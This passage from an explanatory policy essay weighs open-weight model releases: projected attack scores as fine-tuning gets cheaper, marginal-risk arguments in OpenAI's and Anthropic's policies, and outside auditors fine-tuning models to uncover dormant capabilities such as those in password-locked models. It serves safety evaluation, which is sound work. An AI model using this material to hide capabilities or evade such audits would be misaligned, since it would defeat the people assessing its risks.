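| Years after the test | Equivalent spending in the original test | Estimated score | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$1 million | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| 1 | \$2 million | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| 2 | \$4 million | 66.8 | 69.4 |
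| 3 | \$8 million | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| 5 | \$32 million | 69.5 | 72.1 |
| 6 | \$64 million | 70.4 | 73.0 |

If the developer wants published weights to stay below the threshold for five years, the central estimate meets that requirement by half a point. With the allowance for sampling error, the model crosses the threshold before the end of the third year, so the developer shouldn't publish the weights on this evidence. If costs halved every six months instead, even the central estimate would cross the threshold in under three years.

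The same measurements of the same model can support a decision to offer a fine-tuning service, because they have to cover a shorter period. If the developer repeats the test every year, each result has to hold for only one year, and the cautious estimate after a year is 68.5. The developer can also withdraw the service if somebody discovers a better attack before the next test.

Most of the inputs to this calculation are guesses. For example, a new method that added 5 points would help as much as spending 46 times more, so a safety factor of 10 wouldn't cover it. The calculation is still useful because the developer has to write down a safety factor, a time horizon and a rate of falling costs, and others can then dispute each number.

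### When comparable open models already exist

Developers often argue that a release adds little risk because attackers can already download something similar. The relevant measure is then marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the release and the risk without it. If the new model is no more useful to an attacker than an existing one, withholding it gives up the benefits of openness while barely reducing risk. Chan and colleagues write that openness lets researchers without much money study how models work, lets communities adapt models to languages that no large company would serve, and prevents a few wealthy organisations from being the only ones with the most capable systems.

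Both companies' policies contain some version of this reasoning. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

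Critics can answer that small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 50 after fine-tuning, the danger threshold is 70, and every developer may release a model that scores up to 2 points above the best one available. Ten releases could then give attackers a model at the threshold, even though each release added little. An absolute limit prevents this, because a developer could use the marginal argument only when an existing open model is already above the threshold. OpenAI's clause is close to this rule.

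To show that a release adds no danger, testers should also put the same effort into attacking the new model and the existing one, and compare the results at the same budget. Two models with equal scores as released may differ a lot after \$100,000 of fine-tuning. OpenAI's comparison wasn't fair in this sense, because it fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models it compared it with. If the existing model does exceed the threshold under the same attack, the marginal argument seems right about the effect of one more release, but the existing danger remains.

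### Letting outside auditors fine-tune the model

Outsiders have repeatedly found faster attacks than a defence's developers did, which is a good reason to let them attack a model before its release. In their paper on audits, Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send prompts can't search properly for dormant capabilities, and that any audit report should state what access the auditors had. They also want developers to share their training code and settings, so that auditors don't spend their limited time rebuilding them.

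The main argument against such access is that it creates more ways for the weights or trade secrets to leak, which could harm the public as well as the company. Some companies also dispute the benefit. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as examining its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and the experiments with password-locked and unlearned models support them on dormant capabilities.

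Casper and colleagues propose several ways to limit leaks. An auditor could send fine-tuning jobs to the developer's servers and get back only the results, so the weights never leave. Auditors could write and debug their attacks on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. They could also work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws like those for financial auditors could punish disclosure and forbid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competing companies regularly try to hire them.

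Remote access is hard to secure because some internal measurements would let an auditor work out the model's weights. Someone has to decide which requests are safe, and designing a system that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem. An audit that recovers a dangerous capability also produces a more dangerous version of the model, which the developer has to guard and then delete.

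The policies leave much of this to the companies. OpenAI works with outside evaluators when it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible". The objection about leaks is weakest for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. A leak during the audit would bring forward a planned release, and the developer would mainly lose the chance to cancel it if the auditors found a fast attack. Independent testers can still face obstacles after the weights are published. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their models in good faith, and some impose terms or technical barriers that discourage such testing.
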